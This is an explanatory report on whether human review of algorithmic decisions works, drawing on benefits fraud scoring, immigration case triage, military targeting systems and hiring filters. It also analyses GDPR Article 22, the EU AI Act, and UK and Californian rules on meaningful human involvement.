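Parents could lose money while the authority was still investigating, so a careful review at the end would have come too late for someone who had already fallen behind on the rent. A safer design would have kept the payments going until an official had found a serious fault and the parent had responded.

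Wrongly flagged families have names, case files and a reason to complain, so they are easier to count than wrongly rejected job applicants. Even so, the scale of the affair took years to become clear. It affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The software's share of the harm is harder to establish. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. People had selected them as a group after investigators suspected the childminding agency they used. The country's highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019. The risk model helped to select files, but the same repayment rule would have applied if officials had selected every file by hand.

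### The UK tool for prioritising immigration cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should deal with next and what action to consider. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), issued in a freedom of information dispute, sets out the department's own account of the tool. IPIC applies fixed rules to a large pool of records and returns the results in order of priority, and it doesn't learn from data. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and an accepted one takes effect only after someone enters it in a separate casework system.

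The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also checks a random sample of the tool's results each year. The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding whether the department could keep documents secret, and it didn't test how staff used the tool.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training material that the campaign group obtained after a year of requests. Staff have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this pushes busy officials towards accepting.

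A small difference in effort can matter when there are many cases. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, 12 of them should be rejected, and each rejection requires a five-minute explanation. Rejecting all 12 takes an extra hour. Even without a target for acceptances, an official with a backlog can save that hour by accepting everything. The explanations may help the department correct its rules, but it could avoid making rejection more work than acceptance by asking for a short reason for both, or for reasons in a random sample of cases.

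It isn't clear how much caseworkers learn about why a recommendation was made. The Home Office first refused to disclose what they see, then released its user guides with parts blacked out. It argued that migrants could use details such as "what barriers exist for a person" to avoid enforcement. That argument suggests caseworkers see at least some of the facts, unlike the Dutch officials, who got no reason for a high score.

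The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. The Home Office says the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff don't use it to decide bail conditions or removal directions. Privacy International points to training material that mentions bail conditions, returns and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. Both could be partly right if the tool selects whose cases staff consider for a decision but doesn't recommend what the final decision should be.

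The tool's ranking can harm people whether it places their case high or low. If it wrongly puts someone forward for enforcement, that person may face action because of a mistake in the records. Privacy International notes that immigration records have contained wrong names, photographs or legal statuses in thousands of cases. Someone waiting for a decision may wait longer if the tool ranks their case low, and nobody has to explain the delay because no official has rejected the case.

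In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools unlawfully, but the complaint is evidence only of what Privacy International alleges.

### Target lists in Gaza

The most serious claims about rushed human approval concern the Israeli army's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, early in the war, marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

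According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. It then allowed officers to use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or aid worker mistaken for a fighter. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake, though people on the list were not necessarily attacked.

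The army denied this account and said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said it isn't a list of people the army may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law.

The army's written procedure doesn't disprove the officers' account, because an army can require an independent examination that some officers skip. But the officers were anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked. The army's records of who opened which intelligence file, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but outsiders have not been able to examine them.

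The army has been more open about another system, Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, which mainly suggests buildings and other structures. In 2023, it said the system gave recommendations to human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that year that analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. The army attacked about half of those. Officers, commanders or a lack of time therefore stopped many of the suggestions, but we can't tell from this figure how many the officers and commanders rejected as wrong.

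### Speed in the United States

The US military uses a system called Maven to find possible targets in images and other data. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined its use by an army corps. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In exercises, the corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If the 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, though actual times in combat may differ.

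In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that a person checks every step that involves AI. Given Maven's low accuracy, how much that check helps depends heavily on whether the person has time to look at the original image.

### Approving a target and choosing what to do

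Some critics argue that even a careful check of each target leaves out the most important choice. Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket fire from a district. The commander could attack the launchers, block the road that supplies them, wait until civilians have left, or do nothing for now. If software instead presents 100 homes of suspected fighters, the question becomes whether each home is a lawful target. The commander could judge all 100 correctly and still choose a more destructive plan than necessary.

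The laws of war also distinguish approving a target from comparing it with the alternatives. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither Israel nor the United States has ratified, requires attackers to verify that a target is military and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. An officer who sees targets one at a time can verify each target but can't make that comparison.

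Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have always worked from lists, and that people make bad ones too. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. CIA Director George Tenet told Congress that analysts had used a poor method to locate the office, that the databases for checking targets had the embassy in the wrong place, and that no later review caught either mistake. People both nominated the target and reviewed it, and the reviewers relied on the same faulty information.

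Software could even give commanders more choice, by letting them look for the least harmful of 100 possible targets instead of only accepting or refusing a single one. But they need time to compare the targets and permission to leave most of them alone. If superiors expect a certain number of attacks each day, a longer list mainly makes that number easier to reach.

Both replies weaken the idea that a human-made list leaves the commander free to choose, but the concern about speed remains. A commander can ask the analyst who nominated a building what else they considered, and an analyst who produces one target a week can probably answer. A team that receives 100 targets a day has less chance to ask, and the software may have no record of alternatives it never evaluated.

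### Mechanisms without rates

One well-documented case can show that a type of failure is possible. The Dutch case shows that an agency can send officials a risk score without explaining it, and the Belgrade bombing shows that several human reviews can miss the same error. An organisation can check its own process for these weaknesses without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

These records can't show how often such systems fail. Courts hear from people who sue, parliaments investigate scandals, and the officers who speak to journalists are often those who object to what they saw. A benefits office that uses a similar model carefully for ten years may never appear in these sources. Ten documented failures would be alarming among 20 systems and might be reassuring among 20,000, but few governments or companies publish how many systems they use.

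Records can also understate the problem. A parent who receives a demand for €30,000 knows that something has happened, but an applicant rejected by software may assume that somebody better got the job. Errors by hiring filters are therefore less likely to reach a court than errors by fraud checks, even if the hiring errors are more common.

Time per case is just as poorly documented. The European company was aiming for one minute, the 20-second figure came from an officer's description, and the 72-second figure is derived from a target set for exercises. To estimate how long people take and how often they catch errors, an investigator would need complete logs, including the cases the software set aside, and a second review of a random sample.

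## What the law counts as human involvement

If one of the 490 applicants rejected by the software complains, the employer can argue that there was only one hiring decision, made by a manager. The applicant can reply that the software had already made 490 decisions before the manager opened a file. Many rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was properly involved, so the result may depend on which account a court accepts. These rules determine what an employer must do, but they aren't evidence that human involvement prevents mistakes, since an employer could comply even if its reviewer missed most of them.

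### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In practice this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

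Article 22 is hard to apply to a process with several stages. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified five complications, all of which can arise with the 500 applications:

- People may be properly involved for some applicants while software alone deals with the rest.
- It is unclear whether the decision is the cut from 500 to 10 or the hire.
- The filter might count as significant for all 500 applicants, because it could cost any of them the job, or only for those who would otherwise have advanced.
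- The filter can rule out a result that the manager would have chosen.
- A regulator who looks for a person at the final step may neglect the earlier ones.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear and consistent answers for many real systems. Two years later, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to determine which step in a lending process counted as the decision.

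SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held about her and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

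The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

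Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. If lenders treated the score as one consideration among several, it might not count as a decision.

The case for treating the hiring filter as a decision is stronger, because a manager can't hire someone whose application never arrives, whereas a bank can still lend to someone with a low score. The GDPR's preamble also lists online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks an employer is probably making automated decisions even when a manager has glanced at the software's shortlist before interviewing people from it. The 490 rejections are therefore probably automated decisions under Article 22, although the CJEU hasn't ruled on a hiring filter.

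A ranking that leaves all 500 files open is harder to classify, and the evidence that persuaded the CJEU would help little. If a lender approves most applications but refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score clearly matters. But an employer with one vacancy must reject 499 of 500 applicants, so even a manager who ignored the ranking would reject at least 489 of the 490 people ranked below tenth. To find out whether the manager drew strongly on the ranking, a court would need to know which files the manager opened and whether low-ranked applicants ever reached an interview.

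If the rejections are automated decisions, the employer needs one of the exceptions. An employer with 50,000 applications could plausibly argue that it can't draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting. The argument is weaker for 500, which a recruiter could read in half a day. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the contract exception so that it could apply even when a person could have made the decision.

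### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI to filter job applications as high-risk, even when a manager makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider can't avoid the rules simply by requiring human involvement.

A provider can claim an exemption for a preparatory task, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories. But under the draft, software that scores applicants for a shortlist does more than prepare the manager's decision, because the Commission says analysis that affects access to later stages "operates de facto as filtering". In one of its examples, a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they mainly work from its ranking. Splitting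 the software into small modules wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission would assess them together. An employer also couldn't exempt its filter by calling it a data-handling step, as the engineering framework of four functions might allow.

The draft also exempts software that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, the draft classes it as high-risk, because that choice can affect who has a chance of getting the job.

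High-risk systems must meet the requirements of Article 14 on human oversight. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation
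- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at each of the 490 rejections. It requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For hiring, one recruiter who monitors the filter as a whole might be enough. But that recruiter must be able to reverse the result for a particular applicant, which is difficult if the screen shows only the 10 who passed. A filter that hides the rejected files completely may therefore breach Article 14.

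The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act places the duty to address this bias mainly on the company that provides the system, although the causes include the conditions in which people use it. A vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't stop an employer from giving one recruiter 3,000 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether lawmakers should require awareness of the bias or regulate the risk itself. It is easier for a regulator to check whether staff attended a course about automation bias than whether they reject more wrong advice afterwards.

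Article 14 doesn't apply to hiring software yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, which includes hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

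### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to its work on recruitment, employers can now automate significant decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data if they apply safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

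The ICO considers involvement meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It applies this test to every candidate separately, so the manager who carefully reads 10 files isn't meaningfully involved in the decisions about the other 490. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to in 2025 thought they weren't making automated decisions, but it judged that 16 of the 37 probably were.

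The ICO also says people who design or configure the scoring aren't meaningfully involved in the decisions, because they do this long before anyone applies. This makes sense if the aim is to give each applicant individual attention. But the people who choose the criteria can affect the result more than the manager does, as the two screening algorithms in Li and colleagues' study showed. The test gives an employer that wants its process to count as human a legal reason to have staff review individual files, but no reason to have them review the criteria.

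An employer may also decide that the safeguards cost less than reading the files. It can then lawfully let software reject all 490 applicants and have a person step in only for those who ask. The ICO leaves this choice to employers. On 31 March 2026 it opened a consultation on new guidance, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, involvement counts only if the reviewer does three things:

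- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulator narrowed the definition of the technology in May 2025 after broad criticism. The requirement to analyse other relevant information is promising, because the judges and child-welfare staff in the field studies had information that wasn't included in the risk scores. However, the rule doesn't set a minimum time per case or require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer finds.

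Under this test, a manager who never sees the 490 files can't count as involved in rejecting those applicants. The employer could still argue that the only decision was the hire, which the manager reviewed properly. If that argument fails, the employer must, from 1 January 2027, notify California residents before using the software, give them access to information about its use and let them opt out, with some exceptions (law firm Mayer Brown, 2026).

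Job applicants may have a right to know about an automated filter but no right to opt out of it. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one for hiring software that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

| Rule | The 490 rejections | What the employer must do | Applies |
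|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably automated decisions | Find an exception and, for a contract or consent, offer human intervention | Since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Results of a high-risk system, whoever makes the final choice | Use a system that people can oversee, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Automated decisions, unless a person properly considers each one | Inform applicants and offer comment, human intervention and a challenge | Since 5 February 2026 |
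| California's rules | Probably automated, unless the hire is the only decision | Give notice and access, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | From 1 January 2027 |

### Proof that oversight works

None of these rules requires an employer to show how many errors its reviewers catch. Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen tested risk scores in bail and lending, thinks this is a serious flaw. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people usually can't do what the policies expect of them.

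Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. A benefits agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate fraud model can say that an official reviews every result. This makes the model look acceptable and gives the agency less reason to fix it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Green would replace this kind of oversight with a two-stage procedure. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. For example, a benefits agency might have to test its officials on old cases that include some deliberately wrong scores, and publish how many of those scores the officials corrected.

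Green wrote about governments, but an employer could apply the same standard to its filter. An employer that claimed its manager protects applicants from wrongful exclusion would fail the standard without any test, because the manager doesn't see the 490 excluded files. The employer would have to propose another check, such as a recruiter who reads a sample of those files, and show that this recruiter recognises good applicants.

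Requiring proof also has drawbacks. The existing process is usually exempt, so a strict rule could keep in place hurried recruiters who reject more good applicants than the software would. An agency might design an easy test, or test its officials in a quiet room and then give them twice as many cases. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, as the contrast between the Allegheny hotline workers and the radiologists suggests. Regular tests during ordinary work would address some of these problems, but Green's approval stage comes before that work begins.

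The claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about errors. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that agencies adopted bad systems because a promise of human review made them acceptable. Some agencies might have adopted the same systems without human review, which could have been worse for the people affected.

### Nine roles for a person

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person may play in an automated system. The hiring examples below are not from the paper.

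| Role | Purpose | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias | A recruiter restores a wrongly rejected applicant |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Recruiters read the files when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A recruiter explains why an applicant fell short |
| Dignitary | Respect the people affected | Somebody listens to an applicant's account of a career gap |
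| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A named manager answers for the rejections |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | The company points to its manager when people criticise its AI |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Rejections wait until a recruiter releases them |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | The company keeps its recruiters |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A recruiter helps an applicant through a chat interview |

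Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often require a person without deciding which of these roles the person should serve. The roles need different skills and conditions, and some roles conflict with others. A recruiter who releases rejections slowly provides friction, but an employer that measures files per hour will discourage the delay. A recruiter who spends 20 minutes explaining one rejection can't check 100 others for errors in that time.

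They therefore want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system. They reject the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, since the combination can also produce new errors. Regulators would have to examine the person's workload, training and authority, the design of the screen, and the accuracy of the software. The AI Act does some of this, but a regulator who tests a filter without looking at how the employer uses it would miss much of the system.

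Green and these three authors all doubt that merely requiring a human improves decisions. But if a lawmaker wants a person involved for the sake of dignity, counting the errors that person catches won't show whether the rule succeeds. Regulators could instead ask rejected applicants whether they received reasons they understood and had a chance to reply. An organisation whose reviewers catch no errors might claim afterwards that it had wanted them for some other purpose. A rule that states the reviewers' role in advance would make this excuse harder to use.

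### Accountability, dignity and appeal

Some people would want a human to decide even if the human were no more accurate than the software. One reason is accountability, since a manager can explain a rejection under questioning, admit a mistake and face consequences for carelessness. Another is dignity. Someone whose career or benefits depend on a decision may reasonably want to deal with a person who can understand their situation, even if a program would produce the same result.

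People also need somebody to appeal to. An applicant may have facts that the software missed, such as a qualification listed under a former name, and a person with the authority to reopen the file can take them into account. If errors are inevitable, society may prefer a system that lets people challenge them to one with slightly fewer errors and no way to object.

These reasons support putting a person at the stage where applicants lose the opportunity. The manager who chose among 10 people can't explain why the software rejected someone else, and has never considered that person's circumstances. For the 490 applicants the software rejected, accountability would require someone who answers for the filter's criteria and cut-off, and an appeal would require someone who can put an applicant back on the shortlist before the job is filled.

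Appeals can also reveal errors, but only for people who make them. Suppose that five of the 490 rejected applicants deserved a place on the shortlist and that 10% of the 490 appeal. The employer would receive 49 appeals and could expect to find about one deserving applicant for every two vacancies. At 10 minutes each, the appeals would take about eight hours, twice as long as a hurried reading of all 500 applications. Because the other deserving applicants would never appeal, an employer can't rely on appeals in place of an audit, though appeals may still matter a great deal to the people who use them.

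*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives a reason to be suspicious of the argument that humans should make decisions so that someone is accountable. When a complex automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest person, who had little control over it. That person then shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside in a crash.

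In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in the first fatal accident involving a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame for looking away from the road, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a mostly capable car for hours.

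A hiring manager could end up in a similar position. If the software removes every applicant over 50, the manager may have to defend a shortlist of ten younger people without knowing that anyone older applied. Blaming the manager would not correct the filter. The British and Californian tests reduce this risk a little, because they don't count a person's involvement if that person lacks the authority to change the decision. But a manager who has full authority over whom to hire may still have no authority to change the filter.

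Accountability also doesn't always require a person to have made the decision. Courts can hold an employer liable for discrimination by its software even if no manager approved the individual rejections, and in the Mobley case a judge also allowed a claim against the vendor to proceed. Liability gives the company a reason to fix the filter, while blaming a manager who can't change it does not. An employer that also wants a named person to be responsible could choose whoever approved the cut-off and let them see the rejected files and turn off the filter.
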